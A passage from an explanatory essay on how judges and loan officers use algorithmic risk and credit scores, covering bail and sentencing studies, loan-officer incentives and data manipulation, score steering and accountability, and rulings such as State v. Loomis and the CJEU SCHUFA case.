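Judges also gave Black defendants sentences about an eighth longer than other defendants who had the same score, recommended sentence and judge. In the data this looks much like the leniency towards the young, since in both cases one group gets different sentences at the same score. Only the youth gap has a recognised justification, unless Black defendants' cases differed in ways that the records don't show. If an algorithm learned from past sentences how to accommodate judges' goals, someone would have to decide which of these patterns to keep.

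The tool didn't detectably change the racial gap statewide, but in the 2019 version, the gap grew in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more willing to be lenient with high-scoring defendants who were white. Whether following every recommendation would have widened or narrowed the gap depends, again, on what full adherence means.

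### A tool for longer sentences

Virginia introduced a second score for sex offenders, intended to allow longer sentences for those at high risk. The paper's 2019 version found that offenders just above the score's cutoff got sentences 34 percent longer than those just below it. Yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall, because judges became more lenient towards low-risk offenders.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover. Many judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who then commits a crime hurts a judge more than detaining someone needlessly. Albright gives a similar explanation for Kentucky. Alternatively, the scores may have convinced judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, though the tool offered little basis for that conclusion because it ranked offenders without giving reoffending rates.

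### What an algorithm could achieve in New York

Much of the optimism about risk scores came from a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues took New York City bail decisions from 2008 to 2013 and asked what would have happened if an algorithm had made them. Their algorithm ranked defendants by risk, using the current case, criminal record and age, and released the safest first.

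In a simulation, crime (here meaning failure to appear in court) was estimated to fall by up to 24.7 percent if the algorithm jailed as many people as the judges did. If it instead kept crime constant, it could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people. The 2019 paper on Virginia notes that the simulation also showed a way to reduce racial disparities at the same time.

This is an automation benchmark, and it requires assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved.

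The simulated algorithm was more advanced than most tools that courts use. It combined many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods. They found only one real-world use of advanced machine learning to assess criminal risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board. But studies disagree on whether the newer methods predict crime better. Criminal records contain only a few simple facts per person, which leaves few patterns that only a complex model could detect.

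### The trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the Dane County study as the first real-world randomised trial of risk scores for judges in criminal cases. The court judge saw the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation in a random half of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, so their results are provisional.

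The researchers examined three outcomes separately: missing a court date (18 percent of cases), committing a new crime (25 percent) and committing a new violent crime (5 percent). For each one, a decision counted as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would not have done it, or released on a signature someone who did.

The recommendation brought the judge slightly closer to the tool but left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged:

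| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agree | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Only the tool favours cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge favours cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge requires cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions for any of the three outcomes. The judge also did not become noticeably better at choosing when to override the tool. The difference may be small because the same judge decided both sets of cases. A judge who sees the scores half the time may learn to anticipate them the rest of the time, which would make decisions in the two groups more alike.

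The tool alone would probably have done worse than the judge. The trial gives only a range for this comparison, but even at the end most favourable to the tool, it would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, especially from non-white defendants. It would not clearly have prevented more misconduct.

How much this matters depends on how bad each error is compared with the other. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge when a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, they favour the judge when a new violent crime is less than about three times as bad as a needless cash bail. Someone who considers violence ten times as bad can't tell from this trial whether the judge or the tool is better. The data don't clearly favour the tool at any ratio between 1 to 100 and 100 to 1.

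Testing one outcome at a time understates the tool's accuracy, however. Its recommendation combines three risks, and it recommends cash bail in over a third of cases, while only 5 percent of cases involve new violence. If the tool recommends cash bail because someone is likely to miss court, and that person would miss court but not commit a violent crime, the analysis of violent crime counts the recommendation as an error.

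Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a better rule for when to show the recommendation. When the outcome was new crimes, the best rule they found was to show it only if the tool flags a risk of violence and the other two scores are fairly high. This would prevent about one wrong decision in 100 compared with never showing it.

### A language model as the judge

The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They told the model that it was a judge in Dane County, described the risks on both sides and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Like the Public Safety Assessment, Llama 3 was harsher than the human judge and chose needless cash bail more often.

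Llama 3 is a weak model by current standards, and it received only 12 recorded characteristics of each person. In the test, the model also made the decisions instead of a judge, so the results can't show whether a court judge would follow a language model's advice or decide better with it.

The timing of advice may matter as much as its source. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged legal cases based on testimony and saw an AI assessment either before or after giving their own view. When the assessment was wrong, those who had judged first stayed closer to what the testimony supported. When it was right, seeing it first seemed to help in one experiment, but there was no significant difference in a larger second experiment.

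### Which judges beat the algorithm?

Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm, and that most chose their overrides no better than chance. This is evidence against the idea, which the Dane County results might suggest, that judges are good at overriding algorithms. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and there were signs that they made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to dramatic events.

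Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so the judge couldn't do worse just by being more lenient. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 people, and 130 of them miss court or commit a crime. If only 110 of the 700 people with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's overrides led to 20 more cases of misconduct.

In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge imposed it in about a quarter. Many of the tool's errors came from this greater harshness. A version with a higher threshold for recommending cash bail might have done better, so the tool could rank defendants well by risk and still give poor recommendations. The studies also involved different courts, judges and algorithms, so their findings needn't contradict each other.

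Matching the release rate removes disagreement about how many people to release, but not about whom to release. A judge who favours young defendants would still appear to do worse than the algorithm, because young defendants are riskier. Some of the 90 percent may therefore have had other goals.

### Why the simulated gains didn't appear

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The most obvious reason is that judges often don't follow it. A simulation changes every decision on which the judge and the algorithm disagree. In Dane County they disagreed in about 30 of every 100 cases, but the recommendation raised agreement by only about 6 cases in 100. Suppose it changed just those 6 decisions and was right in 60 percent of them. It would have corrected 3.6 errors and caused 2.4, a net gain of 1.2 per 100 cases. A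 trial of 1,891 cases could easily fail to detect an improvement that small.

Judges can also follow the scores less over time, as appeared to happen in Virginia. In Kentucky, more than half of the early rise in release without bail had disappeared by the start of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Pretrial officers sometimes override the tool before the judge can, for personal, professional and organisational reasons (Riley, 2024, *Overriding (In)justice*).

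Telling judges to follow the advice more often would help only if their reasons for rejecting it were bad. If they reject it because they want to be lenient with young defendants, following it more often would bring the results closer to the simulation but sacrifice something they value. Seeing a score may also change judges' goals. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) argue that risk assessments can change how people weigh risk against other considerations, as well as how accurately they predict it.

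Private information, by contrast, can make the simulated gain itself too large. A simulation based only on the file would treat the defendant who threatened a witness as safe to release and count that release in the algorithm's favor. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that most judges have little useful information of this kind, or use it poorly, so it probably explains only part of the gap.

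The choice of outcome can also inflate the gain, because a simulation usually scores the algorithm on the outcome it was built to predict. Suppose a New York judge jails a man who would have come to every hearing but was likely to attack his partner. If the simulation counts only missed hearings, his detention looks needless, and releasing him counts in the algorithm's favor because it frees a jail place.

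## What do loan officers do with credit scores?

A lender can measure many of its mistakes in money, because it learns within months whether a borrower is paying and can compare the interest it earns with the sums it loses. A bank can therefore tell more easily than a court whether a person who departs from a score has improved on it. Whether loan officers want to improve on the score depends partly on how the bank pays them.

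### From a score to a loan

The simplest way to use a score is to set a cutoff and refuse everyone on the wrong side of it. A lender can also send doubtful cases to a more senior person for review, and use the score to set the interest rate for the applicants it approves.

The cutoff and the interest rate depend on each other. If a loan earns 10 in interest when the borrower repays and loses 40 when the borrower defaults, the lender should approve applicants up to a default risk of 10/(10+40), or 20 percent. If the lender can charge 20 instead, the limit rises to 20/(20+40), or 33 percent. (This ignores the chance that a higher rate itself causes defaults.)

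Lenders also differ in how far they let their staff depart from a score. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied firms that buy credit scores and recommended credit limits from an outside company. Some required staff to follow the recommendations strictly, some allowed small departures, and others allowed departures with a senior manager's approval.

### What an approval is worth to the officer

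An officer might earn a €20 bonus for each loan and lose €100 of pay if the borrower defaults. Approving an applicant with default risk $p$ then earns the officer $20 - 100p$ euros on average, so the officer will approve up to a risk of 20 percent, as the bank in the example above would want. If the penalty is €200, the officer stops at 10 percent and turns away customers the bank would like to have. If there is no penalty, the officer gains from every approval, whatever the risk.

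*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) describes a large European bank whose loan officers could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans but not on defaults. Once an officer had made a loan, another department took it over. The bank also ranked its officers at least once a week.

*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied an experiment in which a bank paid some of its officers by loan volume. Those officers made 31 percent more new loans, and their loans were 15 percent larger. The default rate rose by 24 percent, even though the approved loans looked no riskier based on their recorded information.

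The paperwork presumably didn't capture what got worse. An officer who visits a small restaurant can estimate its sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the price of a meal. Economists call this soft information because only the person who collected it can easily verify it, while a salary certificate is hard information that anyone can check. Soft information is the best reason a loan officer has to override a score, but it also gives an officer paid by loan volume an excuse that others can't easily check.

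### Colombian credit committees

The restaurant example comes from *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015), which reports a randomised trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses and whose average loan was under $1,300. A loan officer collected the information in the field and took the application to a committee that included the branch manager and one or two credit specialists.

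The committee rejected almost nobody, because officers turned weak applicants away earlier. It mostly decided how much to lend, while headquarters set the interest rate. When its members couldn't agree, they sent the officer back for more information or referred the case to a regional manager, whose base salary was four to eight times a loan officer's. Members' bonuses depended on the number, size and repayment of the branch's loans, no matter who approved them, so members lost little by referring a hard case, even though it was expensive for the bank.

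The bank hired a consulting firm to build a credit score from the information in the application files. The committees had the same files, so the score added no information about an applicant.

The trial lasted four months and covered 1,421 applications in eight branches. As each discussion began, a research assistant in the room used a random number generator to assign the application to one of three groups. In the first group, the committee saw no score. In the second, it saw the score at the start. In the third, it had to make a provisional decision before seeing the score.

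| | No score | Score at the start | Score after a provisional decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Committee reached a decision | 89.0% | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Average time per application | 4.7 min | 5.1 min | 5.4 min |
| Loans in default after 12 months | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% |

After adjusting for differences between the applications, Paravisini and Schoar estimate that a score raised the share of decided cases by 4.6 percentage points. That cut the number of cases committees passed on without a decision by about two fifths. Committees also spent about 16 percent longer on each application, and the extra time went mainly to applications that were slow to evaluate anyway. The recruiters, by contrast, made less effort when their algorithm became more precise.

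Most of the effect came before anyone had seen a score. Committees that knew a score was coming were 3.9 percentage points more likely to reach a provisional decision than the control group. Seeing the score raised the difference to 5.2 points, and committees almost never changed a provisional decision after seeing it. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score mainly gave committees a reason to use what they already knew. They can't say exactly why, but they suggest that committee members worry about their reputation and can point to the score if a loan goes bad.

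The provisional decision itself may also explain the result. It wasn't binding, which may have made it easier to reach, and people may not like to withdraw a decision they have stated. The trial had no group that made a provisional decision without expecting a score, so it can't separate the effect of deciding provisionally from the effect of expecting a score.

By the third month, committees without a score decided as many cases as those with one. Paravisini and Schoar think the committees without a score had learned to work it out from the file, so the researchers also compared the eight trial branches with similar branches outside the trial. Defaults were 1.2 points lower in the trial branches, though the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, and returns on lending were 1.5 points higher. The amount of lending did not change. If committees had started copying the score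 and ignoring their soft information, loan quality should have got worse.

### A slider on the recommendation

Costello and her colleagues tested what happens when lenders get a tool for changing an algorithm's output. Their 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. The average supplier had over 7,000 customers, so it could hardly investigate each one.

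At the end of November 2018, a random half of the suppliers got a slider that started at the recommended credit limit. They were told to move it if they had private information about the customer. The other half saw the same recommendation without a slider. Credit2B didn't save the slider's position, so the researchers compared the amount each customer owed with the recommended limit.

Suppliers with the slider moved 18 percent further from the recommendations than the others did. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and didn't lend more in total. Over the next two months, their reduction in late payments was 13 percent larger than the control group's.

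The improvement came almost entirely from private companies without social media accounts. When private companies had accounts, suppliers with the slider did no better than suppliers without it, perhaps because the algorithm already had much of the public information about those companies.

Where several suppliers competed for a customer, the slider made late payment worse. But suppliers with the slider had a 68 percent larger increase in orders, so some may have accepted more risk to win business. That figure is surprisingly large for two months in which total credit hardly changed, and the order data rely partly on customers' own projections.

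The subgroup results need some caution because the researchers didn't register those analyses in advance. The paper also discloses that Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), still reports lower credit risk and more orders overall, with more pronounced effects in competitive markets.

Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that the slider worked by letting suppliers use private information, because suppliers departed further from the algorithm's recommendations for newer customers, whom they should have had less time to learn about. Costello and her colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers thoroughly, while the algorithm has little payment history for them.

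Sutherland's other objection is harder to answer. Suppliers in both groups could already depart from the recommendation and often did, by an average of more than 50 percent before the experiment. *Technology is changing lending* suggests that the slider may simply have reminded them that they could. It probably did more for some suppliers, because many had to attach the credit report to each approval. Moving the slider changed the limit on the report, so they could now depart from the recommendation and still meet that requirement. Either way, the trial is better evidence that inviting lenders to use their judgment can help than evidence of what they knew.

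### Changing the data until the rating passes

At the European bank, loan officers entered the applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). It automatically rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cutoff, and the officers could not override a rejection. But they could change the details and ask for a new rating.

Berg and his colleagues describe an application for a €4,000 loan in May 2009, when a rating above 11 meant rejection. The officer first entered a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000, which produced a 12. The officer then raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. When the officer changed the debts to €19,000, the application failed again. The officer changed them back to €10,000 and made the loan.

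The bank's main systems kept only the last entry for each application. The officers generally didn't know that one risk management system stored every entry. That system held 442,255 entries for 242,011 consumer loan applications between May 2008 and June 2010.

Repeated entries were most common where they could change the decision. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 but did not change the officers' sales targets. Before the change, applications first rated 14 averaged 2.1 entries, while those first rated 15 averaged 3.2. Afterward, the jump moved to the new cutoff, with an average of 1.9 entries at 11 and 2.8 at 12.

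Some of this could have been honest. An officer has more reason to look for a typing error after a rejection than after an approval. But if the officers were correcting errors, loans with many entries should have been at least as safe as other loans with the same final rating. At the cutoff, they were riskier:

| Cutoff | Default rate at the cutoff, one or two entries | Default rate at the cutoff, more than two entries | Difference | Difference two grades better |
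|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2008) | 7.1% | 12.2% | 5.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 11 (from 2009) | 7.8% | 10.1% | 2.3 points | -0.2 points |

The extra risk appeared only at the cutoff, where a small change in the data could have earned the officer a fee. Defaults were also higher when the officer spent less time on each entry, and when the changes reduced the applicant's debts or expenses. An officer needs proof to add income but not to leave out a debt. The first rating predicted default, but the later change in it did not.

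The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), found manipulation by officers across the bank, with more of it towards the end of the year among those behind on sales. It estimates that these incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

### Advice that the judge can edit

In the models of earlier sections, the algorithm turns an existing case file into advice, and the judge responds to it. At this bank, the officers who received the advice had also written part of the file. Unlike the loan manager who misreads probabilities, they understood the score well enough to know which figure to change. A log of overrides would still have shown them following every refusal.

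This reverses the roles in cheap talk, because the officer is now the sender with a motive to slant the message, and the algorithm treats the message as true. Retraining the algorithm on the bank's own records would only partly help. Suppose half the applicants with reported debts of €10,000 really owe that much and have a default risk of 6 percent, while the other half owe €23,000 and have a risk of 12 percent. A retrained algorithm would give them all 9 percent, so the false entries would make applicants with accurate entries look riskier than they are. Paravisini and Schoar cite a similar warning by Rajan, Seru and Vig that models built on past loans can fail once people respond to the score.

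The designer therefore has to decide who enters, changes and checks the data, as well as what appears on the screen. The bank checked documents only for a random sample of loans, and only after making them. It could have taken debts from an outside register or required a reason for each change. Counting how many times officers entered an applicant's data would catch only some of the manipulation. Officers who had used the system more made loans that defaulted more often, and Berg and colleagues interpret this as a sign that they needed fewer attempts to get the rating they wanted. If the bank had announced that only the first entry counted, officers would have had a reason to manipulate that entry.

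Loan officers at BancaMia also supplied the data for the score, including their own impression of how well organised a business was. Paravisini and Schoar found no significant drop in how well the score predicted default during the trial. Officers may have had little reason to distort their reports, since there was no automatic cutoff and their bonuses depended partly on repayment. But the trial was short, and officers might have learned to distort their reports later.

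### Loan officers and machine learning

More recent studies suggest that people add value when they know something the algorithm doesn't, and that poor incentives can cancel out that value. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), uses records from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. According to slides on the study, people made the lending decisions until 2020, and an algorithm made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have seen the algorithm's recommendation when they decide.

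Chen and colleagues find that when the officers used more soft information, they added more profit beyond what the algorithm's recommendations would have earned. They added less when their interests conflicted with the company's. The evidence comes from the lender's records rather than a randomised trial, so officers may have gathered more soft information on loans that were better to begin with.

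*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) separated how small-business loan officers' decisions drew on recorded data from how they drew on soft information. A machine learning model handled the recorded data better than the officers did. That fits the result for the loan specialists, who had only recorded data and decided best with a two-way signal.

*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, compared algorithmic with human decisions. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on risky and complex ones, which lenders usually reserve for manual review. The gap was wider at thresholds where the staff's interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Part of the algorithm's advantage may therefore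 have come from how the lender paid its staff, which it could change without automating any decisions.

How a lender asks its officers to use advice may also matter. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University discusses *The Power of Disagreement*. In this field experiment, officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. The slider provided similar encouragement. Neither result means that lenders should encourage disagreement among officers who earn a fee only when they approve a loan.

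### Feedback in lending and in sentencing

A supplier that relaxes its credit limits to win a customer can check whether the decision made money. If it gains $5,000 in profit on new orders and loses $3,000 in unpaid bills, it was right to accept the risk, even though an algorithm trained only on late payment would classify the decision as an error. Nobody can make the same calculation for the Virginia judges who gave young defendants shorter sentences. Reoffending can be observed, but neither it nor a young person's lesser blame has a market price, and people disagree about how to weigh one against the other.

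But the lender's calculation is incomplete because it leaves out the applicants the lender refused, except where the law on credit decisions requires the lender to give them some consideration.

The feedback also has to reach the person who decides. A judge who never hears what became of a defendant learns little from the outcome. The European bank knew which of its loans had defaulted, but it paid its officers the same either way, so they had little reason to learn from the results.

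## Does the judge's final say make someone accountable?

At the European bank whose officers adjusted the data, an officer could make a loan, hand it to another department and lose nothing if the borrower defaulted, so the person who made the decision wasn't accountable for the result. Steering can also make a person accountable for a result that someone else chose.

Xu and Dean imagine a designer who presents an algorithm as an aid but secretly builds it to control the final decision. The judges take the blame because they seem to have the last word, while the designer gets the desired outcome without being held responsible. Xu and Dean call this "accountability laundering".

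Suppose a bank wants to make more loans than its loan officer will approve. The officer rejects applicants whose default risk is above 20 percent, so the bank displays a risk of 15 percent for applicants whose true risk is 30 percent. The officer approves them and signs every file, and 30 in 100 default. The officer could eventually notice, but not quickly. After 20 such loans, the officer would expect 3 defaults and see about 6, but even with accurate scores there would be 6 or more about 7 percent of the time. A court judge who seldom learns what happened to defendants would have even less evidence that the scores were wrong.

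Xu and Dean suggest using their results on the limits of control to assess how serious this danger is. Someone who hardly responds to scores, like the admissions officers, is hard to control with them. The danger is greatest with a judge who responds predictably, suspects nothing and sees few outcomes.

Judges can also shift blame away from themselves, as Kentucky judges could by pointing to the legislature's recommendation when a release went wrong. If the judge blames the score and the designer cites the judge's right to override it, a wrongly jailed defendant has nobody to hold responsible.

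### When is steering justified?

The best case for steering is Xu and Dean's example of a loan manager who is unjustifiably lenient towards his own racial group. An algorithm that lowered that group's scores could offset his bias. Other applicants would be treated more fairly, and the bank wouldn't have to prove the bias or talk him out of it.

An accurate score can also mislead. If the true score is 0.8, the manager who reads 0.8 as 0.67 gets a false impression from it, but would get the right impression from a score of 0.94. A defender of steering can say that the accuracy of the manager's impression matters more than the accuracy of the score.

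That defence works for a judge who shares the designer's goal but misreads the numbers. He wants to apply the bank's limit and can't, so he would probably welcome the correction. The manager who favours his own group would not, though the bank is entitled to overrule him. A court judge who thinks young defendants deserve less punishment has a much better objection, because the law leaves that question to the judge, not the score's designer.

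Steering can also do harm when the goal is good. The designer knowingly gives the judge a wrong score, and a judge who finds out may stop trusting the accurate scores too. The adjusted scores would also mislead other people who read the file, such as a colleague who covers for the manager during his holiday. The correction is based on the manager's usual behaviour, so if he is impartial in a given case, the lowered score becomes a penalty.

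The people being judged also have a complaint. Xu and Dean's pretrial algorithm gives a woman and a man different scores even though its assessment supports the same decision for both. Neither score reflects that assessment, and neither defendant did anything to cause the difference. In American lending, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, would also restrict a correction by race. It bars lenders from considering an applicant's race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction unless another law permits or requires it.

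### Would disclosure solve the problem?

If the designer tells the judge how the algorithm adjusts its scores, the deception ends. The adjustment may still steer the judge's decisions, depending on why the judge and designer disagreed. The manager who misreads probabilities can keep using the stretched scores because they help him do what he wants, but the manager who favours his own group can reverse the adjustment, as the judge did in the alternating game.

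Disclosure therefore tends to prevent steering that the judge would resist, but not steering that the judge accepts. The prosecutor's test is an exception, because the court judge knew exactly how it was designed and still served the prosecutor's purpose.

Telling the judge also doesn't help the woman and the man with different scores, because the difference remains. To contest it, they would need to see both the algorithm's prediction and the number it showed the judge. Keeping both numbers on file would also help divide the responsibility. In the example of the bank that wanted more loans, the file would show that the algorithm predicted 30 percent but displayed 15, so a reviewer could see that the officer had applied the limit correctly to a false number. If only the 15 were on file, the officer would look careless or unlucky.

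### Fairness once a person decides

A designer can sometimes reduce a judge's bias, without misreporting anything, by choosing what the algorithm takes into account. Designers commonly try to make algorithms fairer by removing protected traits, such as race or sex, from the data. Gillis (2025), summarising a model and an experiment in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, reports that removing these traits may not reduce disparities when a person makes the decision, and can increase them.

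The person still knows the applicant's sex and has beliefs about how it relates to performance. Suppose a manager rates applicants with identical qualifications, half of them women. The men later average 62 on a 100-point performance scale and the women 58, but the manager believes the gap is 10 points. An algorithm that ignores sex predicts 60 for everyone. The manager realises that 60 is an average of men and women, so he uses his own belief to split it into 65 for the men and 55 for the women. If the algorithm instead uses sex and reports 62 and 58, he has no reason to adjust the scores, because they already account for the difference.

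| | Gap if the algorithm decides | Gap if the manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm ignores sex | 0 points | 10 points |
| Algorithm uses sex | 4 points | 4 points |

Removing sex as an input closes the gap when the algorithm decides alone, but more than doubles it when the manager decides. The scores of 62 and 58 are the algorithm's actual predictions, unlike scores adjusted by Xu and Dean's correction.

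The result depends on the manager's beliefs and on his reason for treating women differently. If he thought the gap was only 2 points, the scores that use sex would raise his estimate to 4. Better information can correct a mistaken belief, but a manager who prefers to hire men will go on doing so. If the 4-point gap came from biased performance reviews, the algorithm would pass that bias on and make it look objective.

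Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) registered the experiment under the same title and planned to recruit 1,250 American adults online. Participants predicted people's performance using averages that were either separate for women and men or combined, with three versions of each condition. The researchers expected the separate averages to raise predictions for women relative to men. According to Gillis, the results confirmed that leaving out protected traits can have unintended consequences for fairness.

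This is useful support for the mechanism, though the participants were members of the public who weren't actually hiring anyone. The main outcome was the difference between assessments of women and men, and a smaller difference doesn't necessarily mean the assessments were more accurate.

### What a Wisconsin court accepted as a human decision

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether a sentencing court may use a score that takes gender into account. Eric Loomis wanted a new sentence because the circuit court had seen his scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment. He argued that this violated due process, partly because COMPAS used gender.

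The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument that using gender in the scores violated due process. It reasoned that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women, so including it made the scores more accurate. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, and the court did not rule on one. Regulation B forbids lenders from using gender in this way.

Loomis also objected that he couldn't check the formula, because its developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. But the report listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as his past arrests, and the court considered it enough that he could verify those and dispute the resulting scores. He could have corrected a wrong number of arrests, but he had no way to show that the formula gave arrests too much weight.

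The third objection was that COMPAS describes groups, not individuals. The court replied that a judge who considers the score along with other information can still reach an individual sentence. It therefore barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating it as the determining factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

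These limits are hard to apply consistently, because the court also allowed judges to use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Suppose two similar offenders would both normally go to prison, and the judge diverts the one with the lower score. The other goes to prison because of a higher score, which is what the limits were supposed to prevent.

Every presentence report with COMPAS scores now has to include a written notice of the limits and several warnings. The warnings are that Northpointe has kept the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. Another is that, at the time of the ruling, nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and the notice was to change if somebody did. The last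 is that COMPAS was meant for Department of Corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the score but no way to act on that doubt. A judge who reads that the tool may overestimate minority defendants' risk doesn't learn how much to correct the score, if at all, so one judge may ignore the score while another ignores the warning.

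It is also hard to tell whether a judge has kept within the limits. At sentencing, the circuit court gave the risk assessment as one of its reasons for ruling out probation. Later, at a hearing on Loomis's challenge, it said the sentence would have been the same without the score. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the circuit court had given the score little or no weight.

The circuit court may have been right that it would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score, but people can't easily know what they would have decided without a number they have already seen. A randomised trial can estimate how many decisions a score changes across a court, but it can't establish whether the score changed Loomis's sentence.

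In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson joined the majority but added that a court considering a risk assessment tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. An appeal court could then examine that reasoning, but a judge who had simply followed the score could still write down other reasons.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

European law approaches the same question through the score's effect. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might hope to avoid this rule by placing a person between the algorithm and the final decision.

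The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) considered such an arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

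The CJEU held that producing the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU therefore treated the score as decisive, even though the bank formally made the final decision. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the ruling as the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

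The court mainly argued that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in responsibility. SCHUFA would not owe OQ the fuller explanation that the law requires for automated decisions, and the bank generally couldn't give it because it doesn't know how the score works. This is close to accountability laundering, though without any hidden intent. The court closed the gap by placing the duty on SCHUFA, which has the information.

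A score that counts as an automated decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract between the person and the company responsible, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring qualified as such a law. That court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

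The CJEU's test is harder to evade with a well-worded explanation than the one in *Loomis*, but a refusal that follows a low score isn't always caused by the score. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its officers would have refused 95 of them based on the rest of the file, the score added two refusals. If they would have refused only 40, it added 57. Similarly, the judge in Dane County usually made the recommended decision even without seeing the recommendation.

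The court also didn't say how much reliance is too much. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expected its staff to disagree with an assessment such as COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases. One court might see agreement in the other 90 percent as strong reliance, while another might see it as sound professional judgement. A bank that wanted to stay outside the rule could have its staff approve a few low-scoring applicants, whether or not they were the right ones to approve.

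### Oversight and reasons

The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating the design of the tool. Under Article 14, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. High-risk systems include those used to score individuals' credit, recruit staff, and help courts interpret facts and law.

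These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses of this kind and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 is meant to secure more than the power to override, but that power is the easiest part to show an inspector. A loan officer may have an override button and still avoid using it for fear of blame. That fear depends on how the employer reacts to overrides, which the system's provider doesn't control.

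American lenders have to explain refusals whether or not an algorithm was involved. Regulation B entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, a lender that combines a score with human review must base its reasons on the factors in the score if the applicant failed at that stage, or on what the officer reviewed if the applicant passed the score but the officer refused the loan. If the score was neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and the officer refused the loan after a review, the reasons must come from both.

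This is a practical way to identify who made the decision without measuring how strongly the officer relied on the score. But it works best when the stages are separate. An officer who reads the file with the score already on the screen may not know which of the two led to the refusal. The applicant also gets reasons from the notice, such as high debts, but can't tell from it whether the displayed score was the algorithm's real prediction.

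### Can oversight rules make things worse?

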